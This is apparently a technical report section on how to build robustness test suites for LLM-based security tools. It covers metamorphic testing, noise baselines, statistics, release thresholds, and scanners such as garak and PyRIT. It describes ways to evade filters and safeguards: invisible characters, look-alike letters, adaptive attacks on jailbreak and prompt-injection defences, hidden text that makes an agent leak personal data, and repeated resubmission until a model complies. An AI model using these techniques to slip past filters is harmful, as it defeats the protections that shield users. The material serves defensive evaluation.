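A check that relies on different evidence from the model is less likely to fail on the same inputs. Static analysis examines code without running it, using rules about how data flows through a program. Changing comments doesn't affect the results, and renaming a local variable normally doesn't either. According to Lekssays and colleagues, static analysis covers a lot of code but often raises false alarms, because it can't confirm what happens when the program runs.

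Fixed rules can also miss many vulnerabilities. Lekssays and colleagues ran Joern's ready-made scanner on 50 of their samples, and it found none of the vulnerable ones. The scanner checks for a fixed list of risky functions, but developers often call those functions through wrappers with different names. The sample was small, and half of it consisted of cases that the team's own detector had misclassified, so the result is weak evidence about static analysis in general. But it shows that a conventional tool can also depend on names.

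Running the code provides more direct evidence. If a tester calls either version of `last_reading` with an empty list under a memory checker, the checker can report the invalid read regardless of the comments. The same test with a list of five numbers finds nothing. Fuzzing tools try many inputs to improve the odds of triggering a bug, but they rarely reach every path through a large program. Suspicious code also has to run in isolation, and a malicious program may do nothing harmful until it runs outside the test environment.

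Email filters can use the sender's history, the age of a linked domain and whether the message came from the address shown. Small changes to the wording don't affect these signals, which helps explain how Microsoft's layered filtering could flag most of the tag-character campaign without relying on the tag characters. The signals are weaker against an attacker who has taken over a trusted account, and filters that use them can penalise honest senders with no history.

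A fixed limit on an AI agent's actions can serve the same purpose. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, hidden text made a model email personal data to an attacker. A rule that lets the agent email only addresses the user has approved would block that email even if the model followed the hidden instruction, but it would also block some messages the user wants to send.

### Attackers who know the defence

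An attacker who knows a defence's fixed rules can work out what to avoid. If a filter removes invisible characters, the attacker can use synonyms. If a defence takes a vote across altered copies of a message, the attacker can search for a message that survives most alterations. In *ALIBI*, comments adapted to each detector succeeded far more often than one fixed comment. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers introducing many of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

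This is a strong objection to any claim that a defence stops attacks in general, but it applies to some defences more than others. An attacker who knows that a filter deletes zero-width characters still gains nothing by inserting them, provided that the main model also receives the cleaned text. The attacker has to use a different change, which may be visible to a reader or weaken the message. Training and voting offer no such guarantee, because they only make errors less likely on the inputs their developers tried.

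A defence that an attacker can eventually beat may still force the attacker to make more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker needs about three attempts on average. If a defence reduces the chance to 1%, the average rises to 100, which gives an operator who limits or monitors repeated submissions many more opportunities to notice the attack. This protection largely disappears if the attacker has a copy of the tool and can make the attempts in private.

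A simple cleaning step can be a lasting fix for failures caused by accidental input changes, as long as it doesn't damage text in the languages and symbols that the tool's users need. Someone who accidentally pastes a zero-width space into a question has no reason to try another invisible character when the software removes it.

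## How to build a test suite for an LLM-based security tool

The same defence can work well in one product and badly in another, so operators need to test the finished tool with its own model, settings and cleaning steps. A suitable test suite submits each input in its original and altered forms, compares the verdicts, and checks how many of the differences would have occurred even without the alteration.

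### Checking a relation instead of an answer

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the correct one. Software testers call it the oracle problem when nobody knows the correct output or finding it takes too much work. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking a relation between several outputs instead. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that no path is shorter than the one the program returns. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from A to C must be as long as the shortest path from C to A. If the program gives two different lengths, at least one of them is wrong.

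For a security tool, the relation is that a harmless change leaves the verdict the same. If f(x) is the tool's verdict on input x, then

x₂ is a harmless variant of x₁ ⇒ f(x₂) = f(x₁).

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a metamorphic test into four steps. The tester chooses the original inputs, transforms them into variants, runs the system on both, and checks whether the expected relation between the outputs holds. None of these steps requires knowing the correct answer, so an operator can run the test on last month's real messages without labelling them first.

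A tool can pass a metamorphic test by giving the same wrong answer to the original input and the changed one. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4, using 36 metamorphic relations and four language tasks. The relation being tested failed in 18% of the tests. In 11%, it failed although the model's original answer was right, so an ordinary test on the original input would have missed the problem. In about 27%, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong, so a security test suite also needs labelled inputs to catch these errors.

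### Inputs and variants

The labelled inputs should include threats, ordinary harmless traffic, and harmless items that resemble attacks. The suite should report results for each group separately, because PIDS-Bench showed how much they can differ.

For code, the developer's fix of a flawed function is a difficult harmless example, because the two versions may differ by only a line or two. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 real flaws and their fixes. Even strong models such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 analysed both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of the pairs.

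Test data can also reveal the answer. For part of their study, Lu and colleagues used programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with known flaws. They first deleted comments such as "FLAW", renamed functions with suggestive names and replaced printed messages that revealed the label. Without this step, a tool could score well by reading the hints.

A perturbation generator is a program that makes the variants. For an email filter, it might add typos, zero-width characters or look-alike letters. For a code scanner, it might rename variables or add comments. It should first make each type of change separately, so that the tester can tell which one caused a flip, and then combine some of them. It should apply the same changes to the harmless inputs. The tester should save the variants, because a generator that uses random choices or a language model may produce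 different ones next time.

### Checking that a change is harmless

If a variant is no longer a threat, counting a "harmless" verdict as a failure makes the tool look worse than it is. Cho and colleagues inspected 967 failed relations by hand and found that 62% were real faults in the model. Most of the false alarms came from faulty changes to the input. In one case, the generator changed "capital" to "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?", a misspelling that even a person might struggle to read.

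For text, the most direct check is to have people read the variants. Two readers who don't know the tool's verdicts can each say what an altered message asks the recipient to do and whether it is still a threat. The tester then removes or relabels the variants that fail this check. The tester should do this before anyone looks at the tool's results, because it is tempting to call a variant unfair once the tool has failed on it. In a large test suite, people can check a random sample from each type of change and reject the whole type if too many of the sampled variants are faulty.

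Prompt injections need a further check because they are meant to work on a model. The tester can send the altered text to the main model without the filter and see whether the model still follows the injected instruction. If it doesn't, the variant may have evaded the filter only because it no longer works as an attack.

Paraphrases are particularly difficult to use in content moderation tests. *Jagged Judges* (2026) points out that exact wording can decide whether a message breaks a rule, so two sentences that mean the same in conversation may differ under a policy. The study instead adds 64 random characters to the operator's instructions, labelled as text to ignore, so a changed verdict can't reflect a change in the message's meaning. This is a useful control, but real users and attackers rarely make such a change, so it can't replace the other variants.

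Code allows stricter checks. The altered program should compile, pass the same functional tests as the original, and still contain the flaw. Lu and colleagues marked the lines that caused each flaw so that their 26 types of edit would not touch them. They then required each of 100 altered programs to compile and had two people independently check that its meaning was unchanged. The reviewers agreed closely (kappa = 0.88). Five programs still failed at first and needed revision.

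Lu and colleagues used small artificial programs for this part because automatic edits to real software can easily alter a flaw that depends on several functions or on how the program is built. A tool that fails on these programs is unlikely to be reliable on larger ones, but success on them is weaker evidence of reliability.

A working exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw, is the most direct evidence that the flaw has survived. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires in its benchmark, AFCRA-Bench, that the exploit work on the altered code and fail on the version the developer repaired. If an edit breaks the original exploit, an evaluator may adapt it to the new code, but the adapted version must meet the same two conditions.

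The earlier function `last_reading` shows why both parts of the rule matter. The exploit could be a call with an empty list. If this call still causes an invalid read after the variables are renamed, the flaw is still there. A repaired version would check for an empty list and return an error. If the exploit also "worked" on that version, the cause would be something other than the original flaw, such as a fault in the test program.

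### Why identical inputs get different verdicts

Many tools sample each token partly at random, which is one cause of run-to-run noise. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the most probable token, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* notes that the same prompt can still produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other requests.

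This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real models keep more digits, but they perform billions of such operations.

Despite rounding, adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers may change the order of additions with the size of the batch. That size depends on other people's requests at that moment, which a user can't control. A fixed random seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not remove this noise. An operator who runs the model on their own servers can remove it with software that gives the same result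 whatever the batch size.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly between repeated runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Inputs whose results change when the tester resubmits them are therefore likely to be the same borderline ones whose results change after an edit.

Even at temperature zero, the noise can be large enough to affect a security test. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to look for vulnerabilities in add-on instructions for AI agents. At temperature zero, 11 of 200 verdicts (5.5%) changed between runs, and 18 (9%) changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether models refuse harmful requests, reports an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at a temperature of 1.

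The experiment by Cho and colleagues also included a relation that left the input unchanged. It failed in 10% of tests, compared with an average of 18% for all 36 relations. Some of these failures may be errors by the software that compared free-text answers, but such errors would affect the other relations too. Without this control, a reader might attribute the whole 18% to the altered inputs.

Tools that list findings vary more than those that give one verdict. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, which produced between 125 and 147 findings each. On average, three scans together contained 75.8% of all the findings from the ten scans, and five contained 85.7%. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), none of the tested models gave consistent results over three runs, although Gemini came close.

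Models may report known flaws more consistently than this suggests. Snyk, which sells a code scanner, repeated identical scans five times with several models for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the 158 findings that matched a result from Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans. The models also reported 161 findings that the scanner had not, of which 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 in all five. Some of these may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed. Either way, a tester who scans a program once before an edit and once after could see many findings disappear even if the edit had no effect.

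### A test with 400 threats

In an invented example, an operator tests an email filter on 400 threats. The filter catches 320 of them, a recall of 80%. The operator then makes five variants of each caught threat, checks that they are still threats, and submits each variant once.

| Change | Threats now missed | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 16 | 5.0 |
| Zero-width characters | 24 | 7.5 |
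| Doubled spaces | 8 | 2.5 |
| Look-alike letters | 40 | 12.5 |
| Synonyms | 12 | 3.75 |

The tool missed 100 of the 1,600 variants, so the average attack success rate is 6.25%. Some threats got through in more than one form, so the 100 misses come from only 64 of the 320 threats. This means at least one change succeeded on 20% of the threats. The tool caught every variant of the other 256, so its complete resistance is 80%.

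Recall was also 80%, but it is a share of all 400 threats, while complete resistance is a share of the 320 that the filter caught in their original form. The filter caught 256 threats in both their original form and every variant, so its worst-case recall is 256 out of 400, or 64%.

These last figures depend on how much the misses overlap. With the same column of misses, complete resistance could have been anywhere from 68.75% to 87.5%, so the operator has to save the verdict on each variant of each threat, not just the totals.

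The operator also resubmits the 320 original threats without changing them, and the filter now misses 6, or 1.9%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 20%, because each threat had five chances to get through in the main test and only one in the rerun. If the noise is independent each time, the share missed at least once in five reruns would be

1 − (1 − 6/320)⁵ ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. The operator should compare the 20% with this figure. If the noise and the effects of the edits are also independent of each other, the edits by themselves would hide about 12% of the threats.

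The 9% is only an estimate. If the same few borderline threats flip in every rerun, the true figure is lower, possibly as low as 1.9%. Five full reruns would give the operator a measured figure and show which of the 320 threats the filter had caught only by luck in the first run.

A complete report would give the corresponding figures for harmless inputs. For a code scanner, it should also assess the explanations. Lu and colleagues found that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with an explanation that did not match the actual cause. GPT-5 judged whether they matched, and it agreed with human experts about 95% of the time in a sample. A developer who follows a wrong explanation may change a harmless line and leave the flaw in place. Scoring only the verdicts would also miss small edits that make a correct explanation wrong.

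### Telling an effect from chance

The tool missed 8 threats when their spaces were doubled and 6 when the originals were resubmitted. The operator can check whether this difference could be due to chance with McNemar's test, which appeared earlier in Thornton's study of misleading comments. The test uses only the threats that got different verdicts in the two conditions.

Suppose the tool missed 3 of the threats both with doubled spaces and in the rerun. That leaves 5 missed only with doubled spaces and 3 missed only in the rerun. Eight coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 about 73% of the time, so the result is no evidence that doubled spaces matter.

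For larger numbers, testers can use the formula

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the sizes of the two groups. If 4 threats were missed both with look-alike letters and in the rerun, then b is 36, c is 2 and χ² is about 30. A value above 3.84 occurs by chance only 5% of the time, so look-alike letters clearly have an effect. The formula is unreliable when b and c add up to less than about 25, in which case the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

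If an operator tests five changes that have no effect, and the tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require a probability below 1% for each. If typos caused 13 misses that the rerun did not, and the rerun caused 3 that typos did not, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance would be about 2%. That is significant for a single test, but not for one of five.

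The tester should also choose the main comparison before seeing any results. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of vulnerability discovery, ran every experiment twice. In the main comparison for GPT-5.5, the change being tested added 5 confirmed findings in one run and removed 17 in the other. A researcher who did only one run could have reported either a gain or a loss, and one who picked the better run would have reported a gain. The study averaged the two runs and chose its main comparison in advance.

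A test with no failures also leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. If a tool fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

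The limit holds only if the trials are independent. Testing five variants of each of 60 threats gives 300 results, but if the variants of each threat tend to succeed or fail together, those results may provide little more information than 60 trials. The limit would then be closer to 5%. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, adds that the meaning of finding zero events depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them.

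### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses the same saved variants every time, so an operator can compare two products, or this month's version with last month's. But developers may adjust a tool until it passes without making it more robust to other changes, much as the extra training in PIDS-Bench helped mainly with one set of prompts. Keeping some variants secret from the developers reduces this problem.

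In an adaptive test, a person or program searches for changes that fool the tool being tested and uses each result to choose the next attempt. Such tests are harder to pass, as the *ALIBI* study found with comments in code. Their results are also harder to compare, since one tool may do worse than another only because its tester was more skilled or made more attempts. An adaptive result is therefore meaningful only with a description of the search method, the number of attempts per threat, and the tester's access to scores, explanations or model weights.

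More attempts also make it more likely that a verdict will change by chance. If the filter in the example has an independent 1.9% chance of missing a threat each time, submitting the unaltered threat 50 times would get it through at least once about 61% of the time. An adaptive test with 50 attempts therefore needs a control with 50 submissions of the unaltered threat.

Resubmitting the same prompt may be a practical attack. In *The Instability of Safety*, the model complied with a harmful request at least once in 454 combinations of prompt and model. For half of these combinations, the expected number of submissions before the model complied was two or fewer. An operator can limit repeated submissions, and can also store the first verdict and return it when the same text arrives again.

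Most operators need both fixed and adaptive tests. They can run a fixed test automatically after every update and use an adaptive test to look for new weaknesses before a major release. When an adaptive test finds an input change that makes the tool fail, the operator can add it to the fixed set to check that later versions handle it correctly.

### What to record and when to rerun

A test result applies to one version of a tool with one set of settings, so the record should include the exact model version, the full prompt, the score threshold, the temperature, the maximum answer length, any cleaning steps, and the versions of the test data and perturbation generator. It should also include the date and the raw outputs, which let the operator correct a scoring mistake without rerunning the tests.

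The route to the model can also affect test results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests models that check clinical notes, reached GPT-5.4 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. The researchers fixed the provider and disabled switching to another. They also recorded how much reasoning the model could do and noted three exceptions to their standard settings. The same prompt at temperature zero still produced different text on repeated calls, although the verdict stayed the same in all four checks. Keeping a detailed record helps to explain such differences, even though it cannot prevent them.

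The operator should rerun the fixed test whenever something in the record changes. Even a small edit to the prompt justifies a rerun, since rewording changed 9% of the verdicts in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The study estimates that differences in wording, hardware and model version could together alter 10 to 15% of verdicts. If an outside company hosts the model, regular reruns are useful even when nothing appears to have changed, because the company may have updated its software.

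Running the whole test suite after every edit may cost too much. The operator could use a quick set of 50 threats that the tool has always caught and save the full suite for releases. By the rule of three, a tool that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the quick set can detect only large problems. If the tool misses one new threat after an update, the operator should resubmit that input several times to both the old and new versions before blaming the update.

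New attacks and changes in ordinary traffic are also reasons to rerun the test suite, even if the tool stays the same. For example, Microsoft's discovery of invisible tag characters in phishing email would justify adding them to an email filter's tests. A company that starts receiving messages in Persian or Hindi would need harmless examples in those languages, where some invisible characters are normal.

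### Setting a release threshold

The results don't determine whether a tool is good enough, because a missed threat and a false alarm have different costs. The expected cost over a given period is

cost = T × m × Cₘ + H × f × C_f,

where T is the number of threats, m is the share missed, and Cₘ is the average cost of a miss. H is the number of harmless inputs, f is the share wrongly flagged, and C_f is the average cost of a false alarm.

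Suppose the filter receives 100,000 messages a day, including 100 threats. A missed threat costs $500 on average, and a false alarm costs $5 in analyst time. The operator compares two score thresholds. Their recall rates come from the earlier example, and the other figures are invented.

| | Higher score threshold | Lower score threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on original threats | 80% | 90% |
| Worst-case recall | 64% | 85% |
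| Harmless messages flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Daily cost if attackers make no changes | $14,995 | $19,985 |
| Daily cost if attackers always find the best change | $22,995 | $22,485 |

The higher threshold is cheaper against ordinary attacks because it causes about 2,000 fewer false alarms a day. The lower threshold is slightly cheaper if every attacker finds a working change whenever the test contains one. With these numbers, the two cost the same when about 91% of threats come from such attackers. Few services are likely to face so many, so the higher threshold would usually be the better choice here. If a missed threat cost $5,000 instead, the lower threshold would be cheaper in both cases.

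The same calculation can set a release threshold, the result a new version must achieve before the operator uses it. Suppose the current filter costs $20,000 a day against attackers who always find the best change, and the new one must not cost more. At the higher score threshold, the new filter's false alarms cost $4,995, which leaves about $15,000 for missed threats. It can miss at most 30 of the 100 threats, so its worst-case recall must be at least 70%. The filter in the example would not qualify, because its worst-case recall is 64%.

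A measured recall of exactly 70% would not be enough either, because another sample of threats might give a lower result. With 400 threats, the filter would have to score about 75% for the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to reach 70%. Testing more threats would narrow the interval and lower the required score. As with the main comparison, the operator should set the requirement before seeing the results.

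Complete resistance and worst-case recall suit threats from attackers who can try several versions of an input. For accidental changes, the average flip rate is a better measure of the harm. A tool that faces both attackers and accidental changes needs a separate limit for each.

The average cost of a miss can also hide rare disasters. A filter may save money overall by reducing false alarms, yet miss the one message that gives an attacker control of the company's payment system. For threats like this, the operator can set a separate limit on the miss rate that applies regardless of savings elsewhere. The test would need enough examples of that type to show whether the filter meets the limit. By the rule of three, 20 examples without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of up to roughly 15%.

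## Existing testing tools and standards, and the gaps between them

Free software can already automate much of the work of running a test suite. TextAttack and PromptBench alter text to see whether a model's output changes. The scanners garak, PyRIT and promptfoo send attacks to a chatbot and score its replies, while Inspect and Dioptra are general frameworks that run whatever tests the user designs. Few of these tools were designed to test security products, so an operator first has to check whether a tool can score a detector's verdict and not just a chatbot's answer.

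| Tool | What it changes | What it scores | Can it test a detector's verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | Words and characters, including invisible ones | A classifier's label or score, or a translation | Yes |
| PromptBench | The instruction that precedes each input | Accuracy on labelled tasks | Partly, by altering the detector's own prompt |
| garak | Attack prompts, some with invisible characters | Whether a reply is undesirable | Only with a new scoring component |
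| PyRIT | Attack prompts, in one message or a conversation | Replies, usually with an LLM as judge | Only with a new scoring component |
| promptfoo | Attacks written for one application | Replies, against a fixed value or with an LLM as judge | Yes |
| Inspect | Nothing, unless the tester supplies variants | Whatever the tester specifies | Yes |
| Dioptra | Whatever attack the tester adds | Whatever the tester specifies | Yes, with more preparation |

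### Libraries that alter text

An attack in TextAttack has four parts: a transformation that proposes edits, constraints that reject unsuitable ones, a search method that picks which edits to try next, and a goal function that checks whether the attack has succeeded. Users can combine the parts themselves or run ready-made versions of published attacks, including HotFlip and TextFooler. Version 0.3.11 appeared in August 2026, so the project is still active, although its developers describe it as "alpha".

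To test a prompt filter, the operator writes a short wrapper that passes each string to the filter and returns its scores. If the product returns only "blocked" or "passed", the wrapper can return 1 or 0, but the search then has less information to guide it.

TextAttack also includes the imperceptible edits from *Bad Characters*, with a setting for toxicity filters. By default, the attack makes a single edit using look-alike letters, and the tester has to select invisible characters, direction controls or deletions separately. The attack has no constraints, which makes sense for edits that nobody can see, but the tester still has to check how the result looks on the screen.

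Word replacements need much closer checking. One of TextAttack's own examples turns "What I cannot create, I do not understand" into "What I notable create, I do not understand". Its developers examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the edits often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to preserve meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. With the original settings, a tester could easily mistake a filter's reaction to broken English for a security weakness.

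PromptBench is less suitable for a new project. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented it as a research library for evaluating LLMs and promised continued support, but OpenTrain AI's *Efficient multi prompt evaluation of LLMs*, a catalogue entry from June 2026, lists the code repository as archived and last changed in February. The newest release listed in Safety CLI's *Promptbench* is version 0.0.4, from August 2024. The library's attacks mainly alter the instruction, not the text the model classifies, so they can test whether rewording a filter's prompt changes its verdicts, but not whether an altered phishing email gets through.

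### Scanners that attack chatbots

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists 21 groups of tests, including tests for jailbreaks, encoded instructions and leaked training data. By default, garak generates ten replies to each prompt and reports how many were undesirable. It can connect to any web service that returns text or JSON, so it can send its prompts to a filter. Version 0.15.0 was available by June 2026.

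Garak's scoring makes it difficult to test filters. In the test for invisible characters and look-alike letters, garak alters harmful requests and checks whether the model still refuses them. If a filter correctly answers "injection", garak will find no refusal and will probably record a successful attack. An operator has to replace the scoring component before the results are meaningful for a filter, which is feasible because garak consists of separate plug-ins.

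Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* is a framework of components that security professionals use to build their own attacks. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 appeared in July 2026 and 1.1.0 in September. AppSec Santa, a website that reviews security software, reports that PyRIT can encode a prompt or replace its letters with look-alikes, and send it to a web service or through a browser. The browser option helps when a product has no programming interface. PyRIT can also run a conversation in which one LLM attacks and another determines whether to continue.

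The third scanner, promptfoo, generates attacks from a description of the application. Sauter's *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?* gives the example of a hotel chatbot that rejects every message that isn't about a trip. Thousands of generic attacks might all fail, while one of them placed inside a request for a Miami hotel under $500 might work. Sauter works for promptfoo and gives no measurements, but the point applies to filters too. If every threat in a test is obviously out of place, a filter may catch them all for that reason alone.

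### General frameworks

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a testing framework in which each test consists of a dataset, a procedure for querying the model and a scorer. A tester can supply the original and altered inputs as the dataset, write a scorer that reads the product's verdict, and have Inspect repeat every input several times. Inspect can also run code in an isolated container, for example to check that an altered program still compiles.

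Dioptra, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs experiments on AI models and records their settings so that others can repeat them. It offers more control than a small operator usually needs, but may suit a laboratory that compares many products under identical conditions. Neither framework supplies the labelled threats or the checked variants, so the tester still has to produce both, which is most of the work.

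### How often scanners misjudge an attack

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran roughly 5,000 attack prompts against four models, including GPT-4o and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared these labels with the scanners' judgements.

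The scanners often misjudged whether an attack had succeeded. In the worst case, garak had an error rate of 37%. Some of its mistakes came from fixed keyword rules. One scanner rule treated any reply containing "unethical" as a refusal, including one in which the model offered to produce unethical content. LLM judges made different mistakes. One identified both a refusal and harmful instructions in a reply, but classified it as safe because of the refusal.

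Brokman and colleagues conclude that LLM judges were more reliable than fixed rules, and they rank PyRIT's judge best. That ranking is uncertain because they report error rates as low as 0.01% for PyRIT, but about 1,000 labels spread over 40 combinations of attack and model leave roughly 25 for each, so a single mistake would give an error rate of about 4%. If the smallest figures are fractions mislabelled as percentages, PyRIT's average error would be about 12%, higher than Giskard's 11%.

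The tools have also changed a great deal since the study, which used PyRIT 0.2.2 and garak 0.9, so its figures don't describe the current releases. Garak has gained its test for imperceptible characters, and AppSec Santa reports that version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for attack success rates. A confidence interval doesn't correct for a judge's repeated mistakes unless the calculation includes the judge's error rates.

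### What a bad judge does to a test

Let π be the true attack success rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s × π + f × (1 − π).

Suppose s is 0.63 and f is 0.10. If attacks succeed against one product 10% of the time and against another 40% of the time, the measured rates are 15.3% and 31.2%. The second product is four times as vulnerable but looks only twice as vulnerable. A tester who has labelled enough replies by hand to estimate s and f can recover the true rate:

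π = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

This correction fails if the judge makes different mistakes on altered inputs than on the originals, which can easily happen. For example, a model may copy a zero-width character from the question into the word "cannot" in its refusal. A judge that searches for "cannot" will then miss the refusal and record a successful attack, even though the edit changed only the judge's verdict and not the model's decision to refuse.

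Judging errors also look like instability. If a judge mislabels 10% of replies, and its errors are independent, it will give two equally clear refusals different labels 18% of the time. A tester who counts label changes would wrongly attribute these differences to the tested model.

Testing a filter with a yes-or-no output doesn't require a judge, because software can compare the output directly with the known label. The tester still needs a judge to assess prose, such as a code reviewer's comments, and to check whether an altered injection still works on the main model. In both cases, the tester should label a sample by hand and report the judge's errors separately for original and altered inputs.

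### A test harness for character attacks

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) presents a tool built specifically for character-level changes. The tool applied 15 types of change to ten harmful prompts and sent more than 2,800 attacks to seven open models. Attacks using zero-width characters succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, and attacks using letters from other alphabets succeeded in 58.7%. Averaged over four categories of change, the success rate ranged from 18.5% for GPT-OSS 20B to 85.5% for Mistral 7B.

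These figures don't measure the effect of the changes, because the results table has no column for the unaltered prompts. If Mistral 7B would have answered most of the harmful requests anyway, the special characters contributed little. The study judged success with keyword rules and checked ambiguous replies by hand, so it may share some of the weaknesses that Brokman and colleagues found. Its most successful changes, such as converting the whole prompt to hexadecimal code, are also large.

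The study's confidence intervals, such as 82.1% to 88.9% for Mistral 7B, are probably too narrow, because all the attacks come from the same ten prompts and so are not independent trials. The harness is still a useful collection of edits, but to test a detector with it, an operator would have to add the original prompts, many more threats and some harmless messages.

### Reaching the product

A good test can still fail for practical reasons. *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026) reports that connecting a scanner to a client's application has become easier, and often only requires adjusting a JSON request, but a security consultant still has to keep a session open, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire. A wrongly formatted message may never reach the intended part of the system, so a filter that appears to block everything may only be rejecting malformed requests.

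Some clients allow testing only from a machine they control, with no internet access and no permission to install software. Many chat functions also now use WebSockets, connections that stay open, which Walton's own tool could not test until he added support. His account reflects one consultant's experience and promotes his free tool, but the problems are familiar in web security. Testers would catch several of them by sending one known threat and one clearly harmless message before the main test and checking that the verdicts differ.

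### Advice and binding duties

The most detailed advice is in *AI security testing* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It recommends testing with the same model version, settings and filters as in production, and sending inputs to the complete system instead of directly to the model. It also recommends running each test several times, including harmless inputs, and testing conversations separately from single messages. For text from outside sources, such as web pages, the test input should enter the system by the same route as real data.

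OWASP also recommends varying the attacks with synonyms, encodings and formatting to test the system's detection mechanisms. It adds that robustness to such variations has only a limited effect on the estimated risk, because tools for finding a working variation are widely available. This is sound advice about determined attackers, but it is less useful for accidental changes and for bulk phishing, where even a modest rise in the sender's costs may help.

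The guidance specifies no minimum number of runs, pass mark or control with unaltered inputs. Its ratings of testing tools date from 2024 and cover popularity, community support, scalability and ease of integration. They show, for example, that a scanner has more than 3,000 stars on GitHub, but not how often it judges an attack correctly.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) is a taxonomy, not a test procedure. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and treats predictive AI separately from generative AI. A chatbot with a filter in front of it falls under both categories. Getting a message past the filter is an evasion attack on a classifier, while making the chatbot follow the message is a prompt injection. Using these terms in a test report makes clear which of the two succeeded. Like OWASP's guidance, the taxonomy is voluntary unless a contract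 requires it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the article sets no numerical threshold. It covers both errors that arise in ordinary use and inputs designed to make a model fail.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

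Most stand-alone security tools will probably remain outside Article 15. Being a safety component is one way a system can become high-risk, but the Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. If the provider of a recruitment system relies on a prompt filter to keep that system robust, however, they have a legal reason to test the filter.

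### Is new tooling needed?

Researchers often respond to gaps like these by proposing a new package. Whether one would help depends on what is missing.

| Need | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Tools that generate variants and keep logs | A standard report that links each original to all its variants |
| Harmless inputs | Frameworks that accept any dataset | Labelled examples that resemble an operator's real traffic |
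| Preserved meaning | Automatic similarity limits in TextAttack | Human checks of prose, and checks that altered code keeps its flaw |
| Noise baselines | Repeated runs in garak and Inspect | The same number of repeats for the unaltered inputs |
| Multi-turn use | Conversational attacks in PyRIT | Small accidental changes within ordinary conversations |
| Commercial products | Connections to web services and browsers | Regular tests by somebody other than the vendor |

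Much of what the right-hand column lists doesn't call for new software. A new package can't determine whether a reworded threat is still a threat, or give a laboratory permission to test a product. Noise baselines need no new code, because a tester can submit the original inputs as if they were another set of variants.

Developers can also extend existing tools. In December 2025, garak's maintainers accepted the test for imperceptible characters that Har1sh-k (2025) contributed in *probe*. The test generates every combination of its edits, then draws a sample to keep the run short. Rubinlake reports that PyRIT 1.0.0 included techniques from garak. Such extensions reach people who already use the tool, without requiring them to learn another one.

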